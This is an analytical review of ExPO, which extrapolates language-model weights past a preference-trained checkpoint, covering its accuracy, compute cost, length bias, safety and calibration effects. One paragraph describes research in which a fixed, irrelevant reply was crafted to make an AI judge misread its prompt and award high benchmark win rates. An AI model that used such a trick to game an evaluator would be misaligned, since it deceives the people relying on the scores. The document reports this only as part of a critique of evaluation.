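In symbols, Zheng and colleagues use the first-order approximation

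Q(θ_1 + α·Δθ) ≈ Q(θ_1) + α·∇Q(θ_1)·Δθ.

The product ∇Q(θ_1)·Δθ is the slope of quality along the direction of training. If it is positive, a small enough extrapolation improves quality. Nobody can compute this slope directly, because Q depends on what people think of the model's answers.

A toy model with one weight, θ, shows how far the linear approximation can be trusted. Suppose quality is −(θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1, and training has moved θ from 0 to 0.4. The slope of quality at 0.4 is 1.2, so the approximation predicts that moving θ a further 0.4α will give a quality of −0.36 + 0.48α.

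| α | θ_2 | Actual quality | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.36 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.56 |

The best α is 1.5. The gain disappears at α = 3, above which the result is worse than without extrapolation, and above α = 4 it is worse than the SFT checkpoint. The linear prediction gives the right direction at θ_1, but it can't be used to find the best α because a straight line has no peak.

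### How well the steps hold up

DPO does move the weights a short way, about a twenty-eighth as far as SFT did in Zephyr's case. But quality is close to linear over a short distance only if the curvature is low, and ExPO then multiplies the distance. Zheng and colleagues' own results are evidence against linearity over the whole range. If quality rose linearly, the longest extrapolation would always score best, but in all five of their controlled runs the best α was below the highest value they tried. Wang and colleagues also found that quality rose and then fell when they extrapolated weights in RLVR.

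The rise in quality from θ_0 to θ_1 is the easiest part to accept because a developer can measure both models. In the controlled runs, even 5% of the training raised the win rate slightly.

The claim that quality is still rising at θ_1 has weaker support. The evidence is that reward scores rose steadily across the blended models from the SFT checkpoint to the aligned one, but all of those models lie between the two endpoints. If training in the toy model had gone to 1.1 instead of 0.4, quality would have risen from −1 to −0.01, and nearly every blend would still fit the pattern of steady improvement. But training would already have passed the peak, so any positive α would lower quality.

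Even a positive slope at θ_1 justifies only a small step past it. An α of 2.5 goes past θ_1 by 2.5 times the distance the blends covered, and an α of 8 by eight times that distance. The first-order argument gives a reason to try ExPO, but the evidence that it works at those lengths is that the resulting models scored well.

The argument for extrapolating is more convincing for a partly trained model than for a finished one. After a fifth of a run, quality is unlikely to have peaked. For a finished model, the argument assumes that the original developers stopped short of the best point on the line. Zheng and colleagues think this is common because the KL penalty holds the model close to its reference and because preference labels on whole answers convey only a noisy version of what people want. If a run has over-optimized, blending the model with the SFT checkpoint would probably work better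 than extrapolating.

The result of extrapolation depends on the direction of Δθ as well as the distance. Suppose the toy model has a second weight, v, its quality is −(u − 1)² − v², and training moves it from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.2). The movement in v is a mistake, such as noise or a habit of writing long answers, and extrapolation enlarges it together with the useful movement in u. The best α drops from 1.5 to 1, and the best quality that extrapolation can reach drops from 0 to −0.20. Zheng and colleagues similarly describe the "quality" of Δθ as varying between training runs.

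Extrapolation can enlarge a difference between checkpoints that isn't an improvement. In an experiment on code-writing models, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning checkpoints, one of which produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. Extrapolating past that checkpoint by half the distance between the two further reduced time and memory failures and further increased wrong answers, while the share of problems solved barely changed. Extrapolating further made the models' output collapse, and the range that avoided this was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model.

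Other researchers have used the formula outside preference training. *EpiCoDe* (2025) extrapolates from an early fine-tuning checkpoint to a later one when training data is scarce, then combines the result with a special decoding method. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports gains from extrapolating the step from a pretrained model to its SFT version, although Zheng and colleagues found that this reduced quality. It also states that the method has no rigorous mathematical proof.

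### Searching for α

Since the argument doesn't supply a value for α, the developer has to find one by trial. Zheng and colleagues did it this way:

1. Choose a handful of candidate values and build the extrapolated model for each.
2. Have each model answer the roughly 1,000 prompts in UltraFeedback's development set.
3. Score the answers with an open reward model.
4. Keep the α with the highest average score.

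The reward model was not used to label the training pairs or to train any of the tested models, which lowers the risk that it shares their mistakes. The search has little room to exploit the reward model anyway, because it only chooses one number from four to six candidates, whereas reinforcement learning against a reward model can adjust billions of weights.

The search uses data that the ordinary DPO models never saw. To check whether this explained the benefit, Zheng and colleagues trained the ordinary models further on the same 1,000 examples, this time with the preference labels. This raised the reward of the model trained on 20% of the data by 0.09, compared with 1.71 from extrapolation. It lowered the reward of the fully trained model by 0.02, while extrapolation raised it by 0.15. At 128 pairs per step, though, 1,000 examples provide only eight steps, too few to expect much improvement.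 The test rules out the extra data as the source of the gain, but it doesn't compare ExPO with a carefully tuned baseline.

### The controlled experiment on Zephyr

The main experiment starts from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and uses the recipe behind zephyr-7b-dpo, with β set to 0.01. The full run takes 478 steps. Shorter runs use 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the preference data, and the 20% run takes about 96 steps. The shorter runs appear to be complete runs, each with its own learning rate warm-up and decay, rather than snapshots of the full run.

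Each cell below gives the figure before and after extrapolation. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Share of the full DPO run | Best α | Reward on development prompts | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (SFT checkpoint) | none | not given | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 25 | 3.13 → 4.79 | 5.0% → 11.5% | 9.1% → 14.7% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.59 → 5.82 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
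| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 → 6.08 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 → 5.80 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 → 5.81 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

Extrapolation raised the length-controlled win rate of a model given a fifth of the training from 12.9% to 21.3%, four points above the fully trained model. Extrapolating from the fully trained model raised its win rate to 20.2%.

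Each of these rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a four-point gap is roughly two standard errors of the difference. (Using the same prompts for both models should make the comparison somewhat more precise.) The 20% model's lead over the full run is therefore probably real for these two models, but its 1.1-point lead over the extrapolated full run could easily be chance. Each row also comes from only one training run. The dip at 40% is a reason for caution about this, since the extrapolated result there, 16.6%, is more than three points below the results on either side. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the 40% model had learned to favour length, but that doesn't explain why the full run, with even more training, extrapolated so well.

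The lengths of the runs explain the seemingly erratic values of α. If every step moved the weights equally far in one fixed direction, a 20% run would cover 0.2 of the full run's distance, and an α of 2.5 would extend that to (1 + 2.5) × 0.2 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the 5% run, 0.9 for the 10% run, 0.6 for the 40% run and 1.3 for the full run. Under this assumption, each α found by the search gives a total distance within 40% of one full run's.

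This simple account doesn't explain why the extrapolated 20% model outperformed the fully trained one. It would have moved only 0.7 times as far in the useful direction. Random movement grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the extrapolated model would have 3.5 × √0.2, or about 1.6 times, as much random movement as the fully trained model. It should therefore have performed worse. Either the early steps pointed in a better direction than the later ones, as Zheng and colleagues believe, or luck helped.

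### What the reward model was measuring

Ranking the ten DPO models in the table by reward gives almost the same order as ranking them by raw win rate. The rankings differ only in the order of two extrapolated models, which are 0.01 apart in reward and 0.1 points apart in win rate.

The reward tracks the length-controlled win rate much less closely. After extrapolation, the 10%, 40% and 100% models had rewards of 5.82, 5.80 and 5.81 and raw win rates of 17.9%, 17.7% and 18.0%, but their length-controlled rates were 16.3%, 16.6% and 20.2%. A search guided by this reward model could not have distinguished the three, even though the 100% model's length-controlled rate was nearly four points higher than the others.

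The reward model seems to share much of GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers, so choosing α by its score alone can favor extra length. The 20% model beats the full run by 8.0 points on raw win rate but by only 4.0 after length control. A developer could subtract a small length penalty from the score, or reject any α that makes answers much longer than the training run did. Neither requires generating more text than the search already does.

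### Where the 75% saving comes from

Zheng and colleagues report that the method uses about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for the full run. Training for 96 steps at about 90 GPU-seconds each would take about 2.4 GPU-hours on A100s, leaving about 0.6 for the search.

The search for the 20% run covered α values of 1, 2, 2.5 and 3, which allows nine minutes for each. If prompts average 150 tokens and answers 550, each candidate must generate about 550,000 tokens, and the reward model must process about 700,000. Generation requires over 1,000 tokens a second from one A10, which is realistic for a 7-billion-parameter model answering many prompts at once. The four candidates take only about 2.5% as many operations as the full DPO run. Counting an A10-hour as equal to an A100-hour overstates the compute used in the search.

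The 3-hour figure assumes that the developer knows roughly what the best α is. That value ranged from 0.3 to 25 across the runs, and the candidates tried for the 20% run were all close to the best one. A developer without that knowledge could start at 0.25 and keep doubling until the reward fell, which would take five trials, then try 2.5 and 3. These seven trials would take about 1.05 hours, bringing the total to 3.45 hours and the saving to 71%.

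Choosing the length of the training run is a bigger problem. Only the 20% run clearly beat full training, and the method provides no way to identify that length in advance. Trying all four short lengths takes 75% of a full run, or 9 hours, and testing the 19 values of α that Zheng and colleagues list for them takes nearly 3 more. The total is almost 12 hours, the length of the full run that extrapolation was supposed to replace. Extrapolation still saves compute if a team already knows which fraction works, perhaps from an earlier run with the same recipe, or guesses well on a first attempt.

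### Was the full run a strong baseline?

A method can look good because the model it beats was poorly tuned. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, warn that earlier work on preference training may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines that were too low. The Zephyr comparison has some of this problem, because ExPO's α was chosen by a search on the development set, while the full run used one published recipe with no hyperparameter search.

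That recipe also seems to have stopped training early. The length-controlled win rate before extrapolation rises steadily down the table, from 9.1% to 17.3%, with no sign of over-optimization, and extrapolating the finished model raised it further. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have achieved some of that further gain. Mahadik and colleagues' best learning rate on UltraFeedback for an 8-billion-parameter model was eight times Zephyr's. But raising the learning rate isn't equivalent to extrapolating, since Zheng and colleagues' 20% runs with higher learning rates did not reach the reward of the extrapolated model.

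Other papers have trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on the same dataset, and their results vary a good deal. Meng and colleagues trained their own SFT checkpoint, searched over four learning rates and three values of β, and got 15.1% from DPO, so 17.3% is respectable by comparison. But *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) started from a related SFT checkpoint, used the same learning rate, β and batch size as Zheng and colleagues, and averaged 20.6% over five random seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.7 points, so seeds are unlikely to explain the difference from 17.3%. The starting checkpoint and the settings for sampling answers are more likely causes.

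*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also lists 20.6% for DPO. Its raw rate for DPO matches Zhou and colleagues' to the decimal too, and the papers share an author, so this is probably the same measurement. The FocalPO method, a version of DPO that gives less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly, reached 22.5%. WPO, which gives more weight to pairs the model might have written itself, reached 24.4%.

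| Model | Share of a full run | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Meng and colleagues | 100% | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| DPO, Zheng and colleagues | 100% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| DPO, Zhou and colleagues | 100% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| DPO with ExPO, Zheng and colleagues | 20% | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| SimPO, Meng and colleagues | 100% | 21.5% | 20.8% |
| FocalPO, Liu and colleagues | 100% | 22.5% | 20.1% |
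| WPO, Zhou and colleagues | 100% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Because the starting checkpoints differ, differences of a point or two between papers mean little. Against the stronger DPO run in the table, the extrapolated model's four-point win becomes a tie. A tie at a quarter of the compute would still be a large saving, though nobody has shown that extrapolation works as well from Zhou and colleagues' checkpoint. The claim that extrapolation makes a better model than full training can is harder to support, because changing the loss function did at least as well.

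The fairest comparison within the experiment applies ExPO to both the fully trained and the partly trained model. Searching five values of α adds about 0.75 GPU-hours to the full run, which then reached a 20.2% win rate in 12.75 GPU-hours. The partly trained model reached 21.3% in 3 GPU-hours, which is 76% less compute. The two win rates are too close to show that either model is better.

### Twelve released models

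ExPO also works on models that other people have finished training, provided they published the SFT checkpoint too. Many developers don't publish it, so Zheng and colleagues could not test Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen. They tested twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, trained with DPO, RLHF or iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh answers from the model.

The second benchmark in the table, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

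| Model | Training | Best α | Length-controlled win rate | Gain in raw win rate (points) | Gain on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | DPO | 0.3 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | DPO | 0.1 | 13.2% → 14.0% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| starling-7b-alpha | RLHF | 0.2 | 18.3% → 19.5% | 3.2 | 0.09 |
| starling-7b-beta | RLHF | 0.5 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| snorkel-7b | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 24.0% → 26.4% | 4.1 | 0.07 |
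| llama3-8b-iter | iterative DPO | 0.3 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| internlm2-1.8b | RLHF | 0.5 | 4.0% → 4.3% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| internlm2-7b | RLHF | 0.5 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 7.6 | 0.66 |
| internlm2-20b | RLHF | 0.5 | 24.9% → 27.2% | 10.1 | 0.13 |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | DPO | 0.5 | 10.2% → 11.7% | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | DPO | 0.5 | 15.5% → 17.6% | 4.3 | 0.26 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | DPO | 0.5 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 7.6 | 0.24 |

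Every model improved on every measure. The average gain is 4.4 points on the raw win rate and 2.1 after length control. Many of the individual gains are within the noise, but if gains and losses were equally likely, all twelve results would be gains only once in 4,096 times. Some of the models are closely related, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

The MT-Bench results need more caution. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues highlight InternLM2-7B's gain of 0.66, from 7.14 to 7.80, which is an outlier. The next largest gain is 0.37, and eight of the twelve are 0.13 or less on a ten-point scale. For comparison, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.04 to 0.05 for Zhou and colleagues' DPO runs and 0.05 to 0.10 for their WPO runs on the same data.

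For seven of the models, the best α was 0.5, the highest value in the search. A larger α might have raised their reward further, so the table may understate ExPO's potential gains. However, the reward model appears to score longer answers higher, so some of the improvement may come from length rather than better answers.

None of this saves training compute directly, since the original developers had already completed the full runs. Extrapolation offers a small improvement and requires only a search, but a better training recipe can improve the model much more. Extrapolation raised zephyr-7b-beta from 13.2% to 14.0%, while Zhou and colleagues' full DPO runs from the same SFT checkpoint averaged 20.6%.

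## When extrapolation fails and what it costs

Extrapolation enlarges both the useful and the unwanted parts of a weight update, so how far a developer can extrapolate depends on the proportion of each. A model's score before extrapolation is a poor predictor of that proportion.

Suppose an update has two parts: q, a learned preference for better answers, and l, a learned habit of writing longer ones. Let the quality of the answers be

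q − l²,

so that a little extra length does almost no harm but a lot does a great deal. Multiplying the update by s = 1 + α gives a quality of s·q − s²·l². This is highest at s = q/(2l²), where it equals (q/l)²/4.

| Checkpoint | q | l | Quality as trained | Best α | Quality at the best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 19 | 4.0 |
| Later | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

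The later checkpoint is the better model, but the early one has far more room to improve. The early checkpoint's α of 19 is unrealistic because the example assumes that the benefit from q grows without limit. The example is more useful for showing that the best reachable quality depends only on the ratio of q to l. Training further in the same direction does not change that maximum, while training that adds length faster than preference lowers it.

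### Training on data that favours long answers

Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. They trained some models with DPO on random subsets of UltraFeedback and others on subsets sorted to favour long answers, then applied ExPO to both kinds. The table shows the reward and average answer length on the development prompts before and after extrapolation.

| Share of the full run | Training pairs | Reward | Length in tokens | Best α |
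|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | random | 3.59 → 5.82 | 262 → 541 | 8.0 |
| 10% | favouring length | 4.62 → 4.69 | 770 → 810 | 0.2 |
| 20% | random | 4.37 → 6.08 | 294 → 567 | 2.5 |
| 20% | favouring length | 5.05 → 5.11 | 748 → 875 | 0.4 |
| 40% | random | 5.30 → 5.80 | 407 → 594 | 0.5 |
| 40% | favouring length | 4.90 | 671 | none |

With 10% of the data, the length-biased model scores 1.03 points higher than the ordinary one before extrapolation and 1.13 points lower afterward. With 40%, extrapolation doesn't raise the length-biased model's reward, even with an α of 0.1.

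The table also shows that ExPO amplifies something besides length. The extrapolated ordinary model scores 5.82 with answers of 541 tokens, while the length-biased 10% model scores only 4.62 with answers of 770 tokens.

Length seems to account for more of the update as ordinary training goes on. For every 100 tokens that extrapolation added, reward rose by 0.80 points in the 10% run, 0.63 in the 20% run and 0.27 in the 40% run. However, the fully trained model's good result under extrapolation doesn't fit this trend.

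### Training harder, and changing the optimizer

Zheng and colleagues tried training on the 20% subset for more epochs or at a higher learning rate. Both changes somewhat improved the trained model but lowered the highest reward that extrapolation could then reach. Answers became long at small values of α without scoring much better. One of the learning rates was 2×10⁻⁶, which the paper labels as three times the default, although it is four times.

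The lower peak suggests that harder training worsened the direction of the weight change. If it had only moved the weights further along the same line, extrapolation would have reached the same peak with a smaller α. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted and learned shortcuts such as length.

Their comparison of three optimizers gave the most striking result. AdaGrad produced the weakest trained model and the best extrapolated one.

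A possible reason is that AdaGrad's steps shrink during the run, because it divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's squared gradients so far. With gradients of constant size and a fixed learning rate, 96 AdaGrad steps in one direction add up to about 18 times the learning rate, compared with 96 times for AdamW. AdaGrad covers nearly half of its distance in the first quarter of the run. An AdaGrad update may therefore resemble the early checkpoint in the example, short but with a good mixture. This is a deduction from the formula, and it assumes that both optimizers used the same learning rate.

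Whatever the cause, a developer who runs the short trials described earlier and extrapolates only the best one could discard the run that would have been best after extrapolation. Extrapolating every run before comparing them avoids this, but each search takes about half a GPU-hour for a model of Zephyr's size.

### How suddenly quality falls

In the two-part example, the gain from extrapolation shrinks past the best α as gradually as it grew, and disappears at twice that value. Real models can lose the gain much sooner. In the 40% run, the reward was highest at an α of 0.5, and at 0.6 it was already lower than before extrapolation. The 20% run did best at an α of 2.5, and at 4 it was worse than before extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues report that models extrapolated too far write gibberish or fail to end their answers.

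The α with the highest reward can therefore be very close to one that ruins the model. The development prompts come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so they may not show where the drop begins for long conversations or other languages. Choosing a somewhat lower α would give up a little reward for a wider safety margin. Counting unfinished answers during the search would also be sensible, because an average reward can hide a small share of complete failures.

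Storm-7B, a released chat model trained with several rounds of length-regularised DPO, collapsed even at an α of 0.1. Repeated rounds can't fully explain this, because two other models trained with iterative DPO, snorkel-7b and llama3-8b-iter, improved at 0.3. Storm-7B's weights may have moved further from its starting checkpoint than theirs did, which would make the same α a longer step, or its training may already have passed the best point on the extrapolation line.

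### Models trained with other losses

Most of the evidence for ExPO comes from models trained with DPO or RLHF. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to models that Meng and colleagues had released with *SimPO*. These were trained from one Mistral and one Llama 3 SFT checkpoint with seven other objectives: RRHF, SLiC-HF, IPO, CPO, KTO, R-DPO and SimPO. The objectives differ in important ways. For example, KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO. ExPO was less reliable on these models, some of which improved only slightly or not at all.

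Tuning may be part of the reason. Meng and colleagues searched for good training settings, and tuning the learning rate partly tunes how far the weights move. If that tuning has already found the best distance, searching over α can bring little further improvement. In the two-part example, an update with q = 2l² is already at its peak, so any positive α makes it worse.

### Pairs of models that do not extrapolate

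Zheng and colleagues also tried four kinds of model pair other than an SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model derived from it. Extrapolation with α between 0.1 and 0.5 didn't improve any of them.

| Starting point | Model to extrapolate | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 | pretrained model and its SFT version |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral-7B Instruct v0.2 | SFT models from different bases |
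| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5-0106 | separately trained SFT models from one base |
| Gemma 7B IT | Gemma 1.1 7B IT | separately trained RLHF models from one base |

The pair from different bases easily collapsed. Mismatched neurons alone can cause this. In the earlier example of two identical two-neuron networks with their neurons swapped, extrapolating from one to the other multiplies all the second network's weights by 1 + 2α. This changes the output from x to (1 + 2α)²·x, which is 4x when α is 0.5.

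Two models trained separately from the same base probably have matching neurons, but neither started from the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality along the line between them may rise to a peak and then fall. In that case, the newer model can be better than the older one even though the best model lies between them.

Evidence conflicts on whether extrapolation helps when applied to the step from a pretrained model to its SFT version. *Extrapolation Merging* reports results for two SFT checkpoints of each of four base models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by GPT-4. With the best of five α values, the average benchmark score rose by 0.2 to 3.3 points for seven of the eight checkpoints and fell by 0.1 for the other. (The paper prints that checkpoint's average before extrapolation as 45.53, but the five scores beside it average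 48.53.) The same benchmarks were used to choose α and to report the results, which inflates the smaller gains.

Extrapolation enlarged losses as well as gains on individual tests, and the size of a change was harder to predict than its direction. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B raised its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 22.3 to 41.6, and lowered its score on CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, from 83.1 to 80.7. Extrapolating by half the update raised GSM8K to 58.3 and lowered CMMLU to 79.9. If the scores had kept changing at the same rate, they would have reached 51.3 and 79.5. On HumanEval, a programming test, fine-tuning added 11.6 points, but extrapolation brought no further gain.

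Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, got much worse results by extrapolating from a pretrained model past its released instruct version. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the score fell from 75.4% at an α of 0.1 to 10.3% at an α of 1. Accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark fell from 55.1% to 0.6%. A company's full post-training had probably moved the released models' weights much further than training on 52,000 examples would, and extrapolating with the same α would move them further still.

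### Lost abilities

Extrapolation also increases the alignment tax. Zheng and colleagues found, for instance, that it lowered GSM8K scores further. The additional loss was usually smaller for fully trained released models than for partly trained ones, which they describe as a trade-off between training compute and alignment tax.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, a full DPO run lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by 10.3 points. We can roughly separate the additional loss from the total if we assume that the loss grows in proportion to how far the weights move, and that every training step moves them equally far in one direction.

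| Model | Loss before ExPO | α | Loss after ExPO | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the run | 2.1 points | 2.5 | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Full run | 10.3 points | 0.3 | 13.4 points | 3.1 points |

ExPO adds to the partly trained model's losses, but the total is still smaller than the loss from the full run. Real losses may grow faster than this, particularly near the point where answers break down, so a developer needs to measure them.

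The usual search for α would miss the problem, because the reward model scores only chat answers. Adding 300 mathematics problems with answers of about 300 tokens would take roughly a minute and a half per candidate α on one A10, and a program could check the answers. With so few problems, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so the test would catch only large losses.

### Longer answers and AI judges

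Response length accounts for a larger share of the gain from extrapolation than of the gain from ordinary training. Full DPO training raised Zephyr's raw win rate by 10.0 points over the SFT checkpoint and its length-controlled win rate by 8.6 points, or 86% as much. Extrapolating the 20% model raised the two rates by 14.2 and 8.4 points, so the length-controlled gain was 59% of the raw gain. For the 10% model, it was less than half.

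Longer answers also take more compute to serve, which the reported 75% saving leaves out. The extrapolated 20% model averaged 567 tokens per answer. If the fully trained model averaged 450, the extrapolated one would need 117 more tokens per answer, or about 1.6×10¹² operations. After about 1.4 million answers, those extra tokens would use up the roughly 2.3×10¹⁸ operations saved in training. The saving in GPU time would run out even sooner.

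Length control corrects for only one of a judge's biases. A judge may also favour lists, a confident tone or a familiar structure, and deliberate manipulation can distort its verdicts much more. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. They designed the reply to make the judge misread its own prompt, and it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

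ExPO's small search is very unlikely to find such a trick. The more realistic risk is that its reward model and the GPT-4 judge share biases, besides the one toward length, that people don't have. A comparison by human raters would be a valuable check.

### Safety, calibration and diversity

Few published tests show what extrapolating a preference update does to a model's safety, calibration or diversity. The most direct safety test comes from a variant of ExPO. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, trains two DPO models from the same SFT checkpoint, one on pairs that reward helpfulness and the other on pairs that reward harmlessness. The method blends the two and then adds more of each weight update:

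θ = λ_1·θ_help + λ_2·θ_harm + φ_1·Δ_help + φ_2·Δ_harm.

The λ's set the blend, and the φ's serve the same purpose as α, with a separate value for each objective. All of these values come from a search on about 1,000 development prompts.

Liu tested PEO on four base models with five sets of prompts. Of the methods compared, PEO had the best helpfulness score in all 20 cases and the best harmlessness score in 16. Three of the four exceptions came from the Vicuna prompts. On those prompts, the extrapolated Llama-3-8B model scored −14.95 for harm, where lower is better. This was only slightly better than the SFT checkpoint (−14.84) and worse than the model trained only to be helpful (−15.60).

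The scores may be unreliable because they come from reward and cost models released with BeaverTails, the dataset that also supplied the training pairs. These models may therefore share the training data's mistakes. On one set of prompts, Llama-1-7B's helpfulness score was 5.24 after ordinary DPO and 12.81 with PEO. An increase that large could come from over-optimization as easily as from better answers.

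One of Liu's examples shows why average scores are not enough to judge safety. A user asks for the home address of a company's founder. The SFT model supplies one, and the model trained for harmlessness refuses. The extrapolated model declines to give a home address but offers the address of the company's headquarters. The text is partly redacted, but this appears to be the same address that the SFT model gave as the founder's home. A proper safety test would count such leaks, along with refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones.

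A developer also can't assume that extrapolating a safer model makes it safer still. Hu and colleagues blended pretrained models with their instruct versions and measured safety on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text. Gemma-3-12B scored 43.2 before post-training and 86.4 after it, but a blend nine tenths of the way to the instruct version scored only 58.2. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar jump over the last tenth. Safety scores were therefore far from linear between the two versions, though such an abrupt jump might partly reflect how the models were prompted. Hu and colleagues did not measure the safety of models extrapolated beyond the instruct version.

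Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, post-training raised this error from 0.02 to 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B, while accuracy fell slightly, from 42.4% to 39.8%. Extrapolating past the instruct model worsened calibration further. For a model that is overconfident throughout, the error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the instruct model's confidence must have been about 93%. That left little room for confidence to rise, so any large further increase in the error would have to come from falling accuracy.

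Preference training may also make a model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, and that raising the sampling temperature does not restore it. Hu and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety by blending an instruct model back toward its pretrained version. Extrapolation moves the weights the opposite way, so it seems likely to reduce variety further. Sampling several answers per prompt at each α would be enough to measure this.

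### A separate α for each layer

Zheng and colleagues proposed giving each part of the network its own α but left this to future work. An experiment on adapters suggests why it might help. In *LARA*, Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026) trained adapters, small modules that add a correction to the signal passing between a frozen model's layers, and then scaled the corrections up. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

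| Scale of the correction | Equivalent α | Perplexity, six modules | Perplexity, one module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 1 (as trained) | 0 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

With six modules, doubling the corrections made the model worse than it was with no modules. Even tripling the correction from a single module only returned the model to about where it started. Ekin and colleagues suggest that the errors accumulate because each enlarged correction changes the input to later modules. They fine-tuned on code, so preference updates may behave differently, but ExPO also changes every layer at once.

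Searching layer by layer would take more compute than the full DPO run. Zheng and colleagues estimate five minutes per trial, so testing five values for each of 32 layers would take over 13 GPU-hours. Splitting the network into four blocks reduces this to about 1.7 GPU-hours. However, it also allows 625 possible combinations, compared with five when the whole network shares one value, so the search has more chances to select a combination that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

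### Extrapolating between intermediate checkpoints

A developer can also replace the SFT checkpoint with one from partway through training. Extrapolation then amplifies only the latest part of the update, which may be the worst part to amplify. In the two-part example, the step from the early checkpoint (0.4, 0.1) to the later one (0.8, 0.5) added 0.4 to both preference and length. Extrapolating that step past the later checkpoint gives a quality of 0.55 − 0.16α², so every positive α makes the model worse. Extrapolating from the SFT checkpoint instead would have raised quality to 0.64.

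For supervised tasks, *EpiCoDe* extrapolates from the checkpoint at the end of the first epoch past the one at the end of the second. This raised DeepSeek-7B's accuracy by 0.6 points on law questions and 1.7 on logic, but lowered it by 0.2 on mathematics. The mathematics test has only 659 problems and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so that loss is too small to distinguish from a gain.

Contrastive decoding, the method's other component, brought the three changes to +0.7, +0.5 and +1.8. It applies the idea of extrapolation to the scores that models give each possible next token:

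final score = L_ep + λ·(L_ep − L_ft),

where L_ep comes from the extrapolated model and L_ft from the ordinary fine-tuned one. Like DeRa, this method runs two models for every token, so it roughly doubles the compute for serving.

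## Extrapolating reinforcement learning runs from their first steps

The runs in this section use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so they reward verified correctness rather than preference. They still test the idea behind ExPO, that the first steps of a run show where the rest would take the weights.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also allows a cleaner test of extrapolation than preference training does. A program can count correct answers, which avoids a judge's bias toward long answers. Researchers often have the finished run as well, so they can compare a predicted checkpoint with the real one.

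### AlphaRL: extending a line to a target accuracy

Cai and colleagues built AlphaRL on their finding that the strongest singular term of each weight update accounts for most of the gain in reasoning. For each weight matrix, the method has four steps:

1. At several early checkpoints, compute the strongest term of the update, σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ, and scale it up to the norm of the whole update. This gives one scaled vector u per checkpoint.
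2. Measure each checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500 and divide it by the accuracy of the fully trained model.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the vector to this relative accuracy, using partial least squares, a form of regression that works when a vector has far more entries than there are checkpoints.
4. Read off the vector at which the relative accuracy would be 1, multiply it by v_1ᵀ and add the result to the base model.

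The line therefore extends to a target accuracy rather than a target step. This is a problem in practice because step 2 uses the final accuracy of a run that the developer is trying to avoid. Without that number, the developer would have to guess a target or try several.

Scoring the checkpoints also takes compute. Cai and colleagues evaluated models with 32 answers per question, which comes to 16,000 answers on MATH-500. In Khatri and colleagues' default set-up, a training step generates 768 answers, so scoring one checkpoint this way would take about as many answers as 21 training steps. Using four answers per question would reduce that to fewer than three steps.

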